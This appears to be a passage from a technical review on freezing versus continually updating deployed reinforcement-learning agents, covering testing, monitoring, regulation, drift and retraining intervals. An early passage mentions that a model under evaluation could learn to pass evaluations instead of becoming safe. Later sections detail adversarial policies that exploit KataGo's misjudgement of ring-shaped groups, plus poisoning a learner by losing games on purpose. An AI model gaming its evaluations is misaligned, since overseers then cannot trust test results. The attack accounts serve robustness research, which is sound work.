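The simulator would also have to reproduce everything the agent might learn from, including worn grippers, broken sensors and users who give false ratings. Engineers can test a frozen policy that has no memory one situation at a time. The response of an agent that keeps learning depends on what it has encountered before, so engineers would have to test it on sequences of situations, which are vastly more numerous.

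A system that keeps learning after deployment is also hard to test. If learning stays on during the test, the test changes the policy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model under continuous evaluation could learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. If the engineers switch learning off for the test, they freeze the policy, and the result applies only until they switch learning back on.

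### Noticing a harmful change in time

Most updates should make an agent better, since that is the purpose of learning, and monitoring might catch the ones that don't. How well this works depends on how often failures occur and how serious they are.

Say an update raises a robot's failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. A quick check of 100 trials would miss the change 37% of the time, because the robot would succeed in every trial. If the robot does 50 tasks a day, it would fail about once every two days instead of once every 20. Its owner would need to see several failures to be confident that something had changed.

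With 1,000 robots on the same weights, the company would see about 500 failures on the first day instead of 50, and could stop the robots that evening. This is a reasonable way to run the business if a failure means a dropped parcel. Lyft's driver-matching system could learn in service partly because a bad match wastes a few minutes of someone's time. But if each failure injures someone, there would be about 450 extra injuries before the company stopped the robots.

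Monitoring also misses changes that cause no failures for a while. If a robot forgets over the summer how to walk on ice, no failures will appear until the ground freezes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests inspecting the network after each update to see whether the internal structures behind a safety behaviour have survived. This might reveal damage before it showed in behaviour, but the Initiative says mature tools for doing this don't yet exist.

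The case for freezing therefore holds even if most changes are harmless, as long as a few are both serious and hard to detect. Forgetting alone is enough to cause such changes.

### A fixed policy in a changing world

Freezing a policy doesn't freeze its failure rate. The 3,000 trials support the 0.1% limit only while the job resembles the test.

Suppose a frozen robot starts with a failure rate of 0.1%, and wear in its joints adds 0.1 percentage points a month. A second robot keeps learning, which holds its failure rate at 0.5%. The frozen robot is safer for the first four months and more dangerous after that. A developer who tested the frozen robot once and then left it alone for years would be relying on an outdated result.

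The FAA deals with this by treating a frozen network like any other aircraft part. Before approval, its developer has to consider the full range of operating conditions over the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the program that monitors the aircraft's safety in service handles it.

Freezing makes this monitoring easier to interpret. When a frozen robot starts to fail more often, engineers can look for the cause in its surroundings, its body, its memory or the software around the network. If the robot is still learning, the cause could also be in the weights, and the robot may have been compensating for a worn joint for months before anyone notices the wear.

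So the argument supports freezing a policy for a limited period, with monitoring and a deadline for retesting. It is weak as a case for freezing a policy indefinitely, or where failures do little harm. It is also compatible with batch retraining, since developers can retest after each change.

### Accidents, responsibility and rolling back

After an accident, investigators want to run the same policy again on the same inputs. If the policy was frozen, they can do this with the kind of replay used to check whether a system has changed. If it was still learning, they also need the weights it had at the time of the accident.

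Saving those weights is possible but takes a lot of storage. The policy of Sony AI's table tennis robot has about 4.5 million weights, or 18 megabytes at four bytes each. A robot that updated them every second and saved every version would fill about 1.6 terabytes a day. Engineers could instead save one copy each morning, along with all the training data and random numbers, and repeat the day's updates up to the accident. That takes much less storage, but tiny rounding differences between computers can grow over thousands of updates, so the repeated updates may not produce the same weights.

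Responsibility also gets harder to assign when a system keeps learning after deployment. The FAA holds the designer responsible for an AI system unless the law places responsibility elsewhere, and it rejects the idea that the system itself could be responsible. But suppose a robot injures someone with an unsafe grip that it learned from a user's false ratings. The designer chose a learning rule that relied on ratings, the user lied, and the operator left learning switched on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the same confusion over whether the original training, the later learning or both caused the harm. Freezing means that one party set all the weights, although responsibility can still be disputed if an operator puts the robot to work in the wrong place.

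Rolling back a frozen policy is simple. If version 8 is worse than version 7, engineers reinstall version 7, which already has a test record. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, they may not know when a fault began, and restoring weights from before that date also discards everything useful the agent has learned since. If 1,000 robots have each learned separately, engineers may have to find the right weights to restore for each one.

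The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove only the fault. One precaution is to keep a tested, frozen copy of the policy that the robot can return to.

### Locked medical devices and pre-approved changes

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical software that learns, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper defined a "locked" algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. The AI software that the agency had cleared or approved by then was typically locked, and a significant change to the algorithm would probably need another review.

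The FDA also saw good reasons to let software adapt. A program could adjust to a particular hospital's patients or to the way a particular doctor uses it. But reviewing every update would defeat the purpose, and without any review, patients would receive a different product from the one the agency had approved.

Its solution was the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get approval for changes before making them. Congress put such plans into law in December 2022. The current edition of the agency's advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it issued that August. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and the plan has three parts:

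- a description of each planned change;
- the methods for developing, testing and installing the changes, including the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the methods reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan might allow retraining on new patients' records, provided that each new version does at least as well as the approved one on a separate set of test cases. In a webinar on an earlier edition, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained how a company would handle an update under such a plan. The company checks whether the plan describes the change, whether it followed the planned methods, and whether the new version met the planned standard. If so, it records the change and installs it without asking the agency again. If not, the ordinary rules apply, which in most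 cases require a new submission.

A predetermined change control plan can cover learning while a device is in use. The FDA's December 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, explicitly includes changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls continuous learning. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August 2025 edition as covering both automatic and manual changes, whether they apply to every device or only to some.

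US law therefore doesn't require medical software to be frozen, but significant changes need approval, which a manufacturer can get in advance through the plan. Plans are optional, and the agency's advice on writing them isn't binding, although the underlying law is.

The FDA also limits how far small updates can add up across a class of products. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. Otherwise each product could change a little under its own plan and then become the starting point for the next.

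The agency's old definition of "locked" covers a frozen policy with memory only if "input" includes everything in that memory. The FAA contrasts systems that keep learning with algorithms that are fixed and deterministic, so frozen policies that choose actions at random fit neither category. Someone who relied on these labels alone could classify two robots differently even though both have fixed weights.

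### Aircraft that have finished learning

Aviation regulators are stricter, because a single failure can kill hundreds of people. In its roadmap, the FAA (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The developer of a learned system may collect data in flight and use it to train a new version, but that version must go through safety assurance before use.

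The FAA has no established route to approval for learning systems. It regards them as a research topic and thinks they may need new rules, such as active monitoring or repeated certification. It prefers to gain experience with AI in small drones and experimental aircraft before applying the same methods to airliners.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes an early project in which Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company and the FAA chose it as a trial because a bad recommendation would do little harm, and they agreed on what evidence would show that it met the existing rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the three aviation industry engineers who wrote the paper, expect the FAA's first approvals to go to networks that nobody updates after deployment.

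The FAA's roadmap also mentions ACAS X, a collision-avoidance standard that uses risk models from machine learning. Its designers assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, computed the best advice for each situation in advance, and stored the results in fixed tables, which closely resemble a frozen policy trained by reward.

In 2024, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, set out its early position on machine learning in the second issue of a concept paper. It would at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only where their failure would be less than hazardous, which excludes the two most critical of aviation's five levels. It would accept networks trained on unlabelled data only for functions with minor consequences. It left reinforcement learning for a later issue.

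Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA's early approvals are limited to offline training. The aircraft carries a static copy of the network, and even a change to the computer that runs it requires a new review of the evidence. In practice this rules out learning in service, although the concept paper is guidance for applicants, not law.

In June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue and took comments until August 12. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and also covers aircraft functions that may run with no person present. This could open a way to approve a policy trained by reward, but not necessarily one that keeps learning in the air. Engineers can train an autopilot by reward in a simulator and then freeze it, so that it doesn't learn in service.

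Binding European rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, advises other countries' authorities to ask how an operator will detect changes in data, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This question is just as important for a frozen system, because flying conditions and air traffic can change after the network is frozen.

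### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act explicitly allows systems to learn after release. Its main duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. These systems include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and AI used as a safety component in various regulated products.

Two of its articles deal with continued learning. Under Article 15, if a high-risk system keeps learning, its developers must design it to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loop. The delivery robot that drives people out of a corridor and then trains on the empty corridor is in a feedback loop. It is less clear whether its driving counts as a "biased output", since the phrase better describes a ranking of job applicants than a robot's movements.

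Under Article 43, a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the documents for the first assessment. As with the FDA's similar plan, the provider can specify the learning rule and the limits of acceptable performance, but not the weights that will result. Loose limits exempt almost any change, while tight ones require frequent tests to check that the system is still within them, so the exemption spares the provider little retesting.

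These duties don't yet apply because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The package was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products as safety components.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. Article 43 comes later in the chapter, but it sets out how to check the requirements in section 2, so it will probably have little effect before the same dates.

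The Act affects aircraft indirectly, through the specifications that EASA is writing. Its duties may apply to factory machines in a similar way, through the rules for machinery.

### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

Of the laws discussed here, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation applies most directly to robots. It is due to apply from January 20, 2027. An independent body will have to assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function before they go on sale, whereas manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

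A safety function is one whose failure would put people at more risk, such as stopping an arm when someone comes near. If a network that recognizes people controls the stop and keeps learning, it needs the independent assessment. If a conventional light barrier triggers the stop and only the policy for picking up parts keeps learning, the safety function isn't evolving. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the strictest procedure by keeping the learning part separate from the safety function.

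Other requirements still apply to the learning part. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. They must also provide for a log of safety software versions installed after sale, with each entry kept for five years. Investigators would need these records to reconstruct an accident.

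The regulation also comes close to partly banning learning in service. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot may learn a faster route to the box as long as it comes no closer to people than the limits allow.

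"Self-evolving" better describes a system that keeps learning after deployment than one that engineers trained and then froze, but a cautious manufacturer might assume that it covers any safety function built with machine learning.

| Rules | Learning in service | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Allowed under an approved plan; other significant changes need a new review | In force; advice on writing plans is not binding |
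| US aircraft | No established route to approval | FAA policy, with no specific regulation |
| European aircraft | Excluded from EASA's early approvals | Guidance; detailed rules proposed |
| EU AI Act | Allowed, with added duties for high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU machinery | Allowed, but hazardous changes to safety settings are forbidden | Due to apply from January 20, 2027 |

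These rules all cover machine learning in general. EASA treats reinforcement learning separately, but the other rules apply the same test for continued learning to a robot policy trained by reward as to a network that reads X-rays.

The X-ray reader is much easier to retest than the robot. After an update, a company can run the reader on 3,000 stored images in minutes. Stored data are much less useful for a robot, because its actions determine what it sees next, and a recording can't show what would have followed a different movement. The robot has to repeat its trials, in simulation or on the real machine. At one minute each, 3,000 real trials would keep one robot busy for 50 hours, and a single failure would mean that the new version had not reached the 0.1% limit. A plan that allows daily updates is therefore realistic for the X-ray reader, but for the robot it would require either a simulator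 that the regulator accepts or many identical machines.

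## What freezing costs

Retesting a robot after every update can take days, but freezing it also has drawbacks. How serious they are depends on what changes around the robot, how fast, and whether opponents can study the unchanging policy.

### Changes in what the agent sees and in what it should do

Suppose a robot arm picks up plastic parts, and its policy uses camera images to choose where to grip each one and how hard to squeeze. The factory then replaces its lamps, which makes all the parts look yellower in the images, but the right grip for each part stays the same.

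Over the following year, the rubber pads on the gripper wear smooth, so the arm has to squeeze harder to hold the parts. The right action has changed, but the camera image looks the same.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, where every old answer is still correct, from real drift, where some old answers have become wrong. The paper is about programs that sort data into classes, but the distinction works for policies too. A change like the new lamps is virtual drift, and a change like the worn pads is real drift.

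Virtual drift can still cause many more failures. Suppose the arm drops 2% of large parts and 20% of small screws. If screws make up 5% of the work, it drops 2.9% of everything it handles. If the factory switches to 90% screws, the figure rises to 18.2%, although the policy and the right way to grip a screw haven't changed.

Before freezing a policy, engineers can prepare it for virtual drift by training it on more kinds of lighting and more screws, because a single policy can be right both before and after the change. Under real drift, a policy that sees only the image cannot be right both times, because the same image now requires a different squeeze. The policy then needs new weights, a new input such as a wear sensor, or a memory of recent slips.

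The distinction also matters for an agent that keeps learning. It should keep everything it had learned about gripping when the lamps change, but discard some of it when the pads wear. If the factory fits new pads, the old squeeze becomes right again, which Cossu and colleagues would call a recurring drift.

### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues make the most direct case against freezing. They start from Abel and colleagues' 2023 definition, which counts a problem as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. Whether a problem qualifies depends on which policies and learning rules are available. For example, a controller that can store only one squeezing force has to keep adjusting it as the pads wear, while one with a wear sensor and a correct formula for the force could stop learning.

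Their next premise is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024. It holds that the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent, so an agent will always meet situations that its policy handles badly. Behdin and colleagues then name four ways in which a deployed agent's world changes:

- **The agent's own actions:** a recommender that keeps suggesting the same kind of video changes what its viewers like.
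- **Outside changes:** hardware ages, seasons turn and markets shift.
- **New goals:** the owner's priorities change, or a regulator adds a safety rule.
- **Novelty:** the agent meets situations that its training never included, some of them rare and disastrous.

They limit their conclusion to what they call measurable deployment, where an agent with limited capacity or resources still receives a reward that people can trust. A robot vacuum cleaner in a factory is surrounded by instruments that score its work, while one in a home gets sporadic feedback at best. They argue that an agent performs worse than it could if it ignores a good reward that is available.

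### Testing the premises

The lack of a perfect policy doesn't by itself mean that an agent should keep learning. Suppose the best squeeze is 10 newtons and never changes. A learner gets a noisy estimate of it from each grip, with a standard deviation of 2 newtons, and moves its setting a tenth of the way toward each estimate. The setting never comes to rest. It goes on wandering around 10 with a standard deviation of

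$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{2-0.1}} \approx 0.46 \text{ newtons}$$

A copy frozen at a squeeze of 10 newtons has no error while that is the best squeeze. If wear raises the best squeeze by half a newton a month, then after about a month the frozen copy has a larger error than the copy that is still learning. So continued learning helps only when the change it corrects is larger than the errors it introduces.

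Behdin and colleagues could answer that learning sometimes helps even in an unchanging world, and they cite a 2007 result by Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver that supports this. A walking robot that crosses long stretches of ice and then of carpet can do better by adjusting its step to each surface than by using one compromise step for both, even though the floors never change. A frozen policy with a memory could gain much of this advantage.

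The big world hypothesis is convincing for a robot that works in people's homes, but it matters less for a fenced-off arm that handles three kinds of part. The arm's owner only needs it to be good enough, even if it is never perfect. Behdin and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. They allow that an agent could count as having stopped learning if it stays close enough to one policy, because people who deploy agents accept a range of competent performance. If that range is wide, many industrial jobs would not need a continual learner.

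The four kinds of change support learning after deployment to different degrees. Wear is the best reason for a robot to keep learning, because it is slow, it differs from machine to machine, and every attempt provides a little information about it. New goals are a weaker reason. People set them, so the engineers know when a goal has changed, and they have to rewrite the reward before any agent can learn from it. An agent can also learn from an unfamiliar situation, but only after meeting it, which is too late if the robot falls down a flight of stairs on the first encounter.

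The condition about reward excludes many physical robots. Online services get a reward from their ordinary records, such as a completed ride or an accepted suggestion, but physical robots seldom do. Amin and colleagues need a person to label each of their robot's attempts, and a simple count of successes would not show that a robot was passing closer and closer to people. The argument is therefore weakest for the physical robots that companies have most reason to freeze.

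Behdin and colleagues also reply to the safety argument for freezing. They say that fixed policies either get worse as the world changes or require people to step in, and that both carry risks. That is a reason not to freeze a robot indefinitely, but it doesn't rule out freezing it between regular checks.

Their advice to practitioners is more modest than their thesis and easier to defend. They suggest asking whether the system still receives a reward after deployment, whether it gets worse without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three answers are yes, freezing the system sacrifices performance.

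### Cases where freezing costs little or nothing

Behdin and colleagues make an exception for checkers. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program can always get at least a draw, so freezing it can never make it lose. Behdin and colleagues add that learning would not improve its win rate. That is slightly too strong, because a program that learned which draw-preserving moves confuse a particular opponent might turn some draws against fallible people into wins.

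Freezing also does little harm when the job ends before much can change, as in Degrave and colleagues' tokamak demonstration, which lasted less than a second. A frozen policy may well get worse over time, but if no reward is available after deployment, an agent that learns from reward couldn't keep learning.

### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues tested their argument on a simulated rod with a hinge at one end. The agent applies a torque at the hinge and tries to swing the rod upright and keep it there. It observes the rod's position and its speed of rotation. With $\theta$ as the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ as the speed and $A$ as the torque, the reward at each step is

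$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,A^2)$$

The best possible reward is 0, for a rod that stands upright and still without any torque. This is a standard practice problem, to which they added rust. At each step, friction changes the speed by

$$-b_t\,\dot\theta\,\Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The friction coefficient $b_t$ grows roughly with the square of time, with some random noise, and the agent cannot observe it directly.

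For a rod of mass $m$ and length $l$, the agent needs an extra torque of $b_t\,\dot\theta\,ml^2/3$ to cancel the friction. If the rod weighs 1 kilogram, is 1 meter long and turns at 3 radians per second, a friction coefficient $b_t$ of 0.5 requires 0.5 newton-meters. The same position and speed require a different action as the rust builds up, so this is a real drift.

The learner used a version of Sarsa with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and chose among seven torques. It ran for a single episode of 250,000 steps, and nobody reset the rod. Every 30,000 steps, Behdin and colleagues saved a copy of its policy, and they ran the copies without further updates. They present the copies as one continuous run, so the frozen agent apparently switched to a newer copy each time. If so, it was more like a robot that regularly receives new versions than one that engineers froze only once.

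On a pendulum without rust, copies frozen after the learner had converged did as well as the learner. Copies frozen earlier did worse because they hadn't yet learned to recover from bad positions. On the rusting pendulum, the frozen copies fell behind because they came from a time of lower friction and had not learned the larger torques now needed, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The pattern held across 30 independent runs, but the runs failed in such different ways that Behdin and colleagues judged confidence intervals misleading and showed every run instead.

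The agents, learning rule and copying schedule were the same for the ordinary pendulum and the rusting one, so the rust must have caused the difference in performance. The comparison shows that freezing can reduce performance when the right action keeps changing, even if engineers replace the frozen policy at intervals.

A toy problem cannot show how much freezing would reduce performance on a real machine. Behdin and colleagues chose how fast the rust grew, and the gap would shrink with slower rust or more frequent copies. They note that tuning the learning rate might also reduce it. The setup also favored the learner. It received an exact reward at every step, a fall had no consequence except lost reward, and its value function was a weighted sum of fixed features, with no hidden units that could become dormant.

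The frozen agent had no memory, and its training had not deliberately covered a range of friction levels. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot had both memory and such training, and it coped with changing friction while its weights stayed fixed. The experiment with the frozen agent shows that an agent has to adapt to rust, but not whether its weights have to change.

### Matching drivers to riders at Lyft

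Lyft's driver-matching system is Behdin and colleagues' best large-scale example from outside the laboratory. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how it works. Every few seconds, the program gathers all the waiting riders and available drivers and looks for the set of matches with the highest total score. The score depends on $V(s)$, an estimate of how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, a match that pays a fare $r$ and takes a driver from $s$ to $s'$ scores

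$$r + V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose a driver is downtown, where the value is \$110. A \$25 trip to a quiet suburb with a value of \$85 scores 0. An \$18 trip to an airport with a value of \$125 scores 33, so the program ranks it higher despite the lower fare.

The score is also the temporal-difference error. After each match, the program moves $V(s)$ by a small fraction of this error, and the new value affects the next round of matches a few seconds later. When a driver waits without a fare, the value of the driver's location falls slightly. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when there were many riders and few drivers, the estimated values rose well above those of the week before and then came back down. With a frozen table, the program would have kept using the values of an ordinary week.

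Azagirre and colleagues tested the program by switching it on and off for whole regions at a time. They could not simply give it to half the riders, because both halves would have shared the same drivers, and better matching for one half would have affected the other. They reversed the schedule the following week so that both methods covered the same hours. The effects took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so they made each period longer than four hours and discarded the data around the switches. The test ran for a month in 2021 in all the regions where Lyft operated.

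While the program was on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Riders canceled 3% less often, and the share of five-star rides rose by 1%. Lyft's internal estimate is that the program added more than \$30 million a year in revenue. All but one of the paper's authors work or have worked at Lyft, but the on-and-off design is sound.

Azagirre and colleagues compared their program with Lyft's older matching method, which didn't plan ahead in this way. The \$30 million gain therefore combines the benefit of estimating future earnings with the benefit of updating the estimates in real time, so it doesn't measure the cost of freezing alone. They mention that other ride-hailing systems learned such values from past records and then left them unchanged for perhaps a week. A comparison with one of those systems would have isolated the cost of freezing, but they don't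 report one.

Lyft's problem also suits continual learning unusually well. Conditions change by the hour, every fare is a reward, and a poor match does little harm. Azagirre and colleagues still estimated values with a weighted sum of simple factors, such as the area and the time of day, because they did not consider neural networks transparent enough for such a critical system. The weighted sum avoids most of the trouble with forgetting and lost plasticity, but it would not be enough to control a robot from camera images.

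### Opponents who practice against a fixed target

Unlike Lyft's riders and drivers, an opponent in a game is trying to make the program fail, and freezing gives that opponent an unchanging program to attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

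The attackers trained by playing a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly, and learned only from their own moves. They searched ahead by using KataGo's network to predict its replies. They could run the network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone who downloads a program or buys a robot has at least this much access.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was still ahead under the strict scoring rules that Go programs use. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

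A new attacker, trained against the corrected program, then found a much deeper fault. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72%. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

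Human amateurs easily beat these attackers at Go, but people can copy their method. A strong player on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The player also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a professional to beat anyone.

### Why KataGo misjudges a ring of stones

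In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the winning attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a large group that forms a closed loop, and then slowly surrounds that group. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that KataGo's developer has suggested the network learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe. Such a method might pass a count of empty points from stone to stone along the group. The count stops at the ends of an ordinary group, but a ring has no ends, so the count can go around and include the same points again. A ring with 4 empty points next to it might then look as safe as a group with 8 or 12.

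Self-play did little to correct this. Large rings are rare, and when one appears, both players misjudge it in the same way, so neither attacks it. More search helps only if it reaches the capture while there is still time to prevent it, because until then the search relies on the same mistaken estimates.

This fault came from training, but freezing kept it in place while the attacker practiced, so attacks that worked in practice would also work in the match.

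### Whether retraining cured it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions that contained such rings. The original attack gradually stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved program. The attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, still by capturing rings.

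Tseng and colleagues examined three defenses. The first was this continuing retraining. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. The third was a new Go program they trained using a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each program.

| Defended program | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
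|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after further retraining | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers won by capturing rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 steps. The defenses did make attacks require more compute. After the nine rounds, a separate attacker trained with less than 5% of the defended program's training compute won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack on the December 2023 version, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and can't legally take the expected stone back.

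The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes, because an agent that only plays copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that both copies misjudge.

Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer layers into a conventional network. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, this lowered the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They did not train a new attacker against their network, the test that the earlier defenses failed.

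That test also matters outside Go. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with 432 attackers that tamper with what an agent observes. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defense seldom did so against another. A defense that withstands old attackers may therefore just be vulnerable to different ones.

*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two. Shin received a two-stone handicap, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). He may have won the later games because he learned during the match and KataGo did not, but three games are too few to rule out chance.

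KataGo might be safer if it kept learning while it played. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses of this kind but did not test one. Their nine rounds of attack and defense give some reason for hope, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A program that learned from its defeats would not have to search for the attacks itself, and it could force attackers to keep starting again. However, it would have to lose some games first, and an attacker could lose other games on purpose to teach it bad habits.

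The problem is milder for robots. A weakness common to all of Ace's skills, for example, would remain until Ace was retrained. People could exploit a frozen delivery robot that always gives way just as easily, once they noticed that they could delay it by standing in front of it.

### How long to wait before retraining

If a frozen policy gets steadily worse and retraining restores it, a short calculation gives the best interval between retrainings. Suppose the policy's success rate falls by $d$ percentage points a week. After $T$ weeks it has fallen by $dT$ points, and the average shortfall over the period is $dT/2$.

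Let $C$ be the cost of one retraining, including the tests, in point-weeks. One point-week is the loss from running one percentage point below full performance for one week. Spread over $T$ weeks, the retraining costs $C/T$ a week, so the average weekly loss is

$$L(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

Frequent retraining makes the first term large, and infrequent retraining makes the second one large. The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero:

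$$-\frac{C}{T^2} + \frac{d}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{d}}$$

If the success rate falls by 0.5 points a week and each retraining is equivalent to a loss of 16 point-weeks, the best interval between retrainings is $\sqrt{64}$, or 8 weeks. The average loss is then 4 points a week, 2 from retraining and 2 from the decline.

The exact retraining interval matters less than the loss from each retraining. Retraining every 4 weeks or every 16 weeks gives an average loss of 5 points, only a quarter more than the minimum. If automatic testing cut the loss from each retraining from 16 point-weeks to 1, the best interval would drop to 2 weeks and the average loss to 1 point. A continual learner would then be worth having only if its own losses, from noisy updates and extra supervision, stayed below 1 point.

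Retraining is not worthwhile for a short job. Retraining once, halfway through a job of $J$ weeks, saves $dJ^2/4$ point-weeks and costs $C$. With the same numbers as before, this is worthwhile only if the job lasts longer than about 11 weeks.

The calculation assumes a steady decline, such as the one caused by pads wearing down, and counts every lost point equally. If a robot becomes dangerous once its success rate has fallen by 2 points, its owner has to retrain after 4 weeks regardless of the average. A fixed interval helps little against sudden changes. A new gripper or a newly discovered attack can cause most of the damage in the first few days, so engineers also need a way to notice the drop and respond before the next scheduled retraining.

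## Ways to update a deployed agent

Engineers have several options between freezing a policy for years and letting it learn constantly. These differ in how much the agent's behaviour can change before anyone tests it again. Batch retraining leaves the working policy unchanged between tests, while the behaviour of a fleet of robots that shares one policy and receives new weights every few minutes can change a great deal. Engineers can also restrict the updates, or block certain actions regardless of what the policy has learned.

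### Batch retraining with RECAP

The espresso and laundry robots that run π∗0.6 are a well-documented case of batch retraining. Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, trains the policy on demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and moments when a person took over. If the policy simply copied all of this, it would also copy its old mistakes.

A value network therefore rates each movement. It predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and failure counts as a very long wait. The rating, called the advantage, is the change in this prediction minus the steps the movement took:

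$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the network predicts 1,000 more steps, so $V$ is −1,000. The robot moves for one second, which takes 50 steps and gives a reward of −50. If the network now predicts 930 more steps, the advantage is $-50 - 930 + 1{,}000 = 20$, because the prediction fell by 70 steps while the robot took only 50. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

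A value network can help trace a late failure to the action that caused it. In their announcement, Amin and colleagues describe a robot that grasps an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and later can't insert it. A good value network lowers its prediction at the grasp, long before the failed insertion.

The policy then learns to imitate every recorded movement, good or bad, along with a marker for whether the advantage passed a threshold. Human corrections always get the positive marker. When the robot works, the engineers set the marker to positive, which changes the odds of each movement $a$ according to Bayes' rule:

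$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a, o)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

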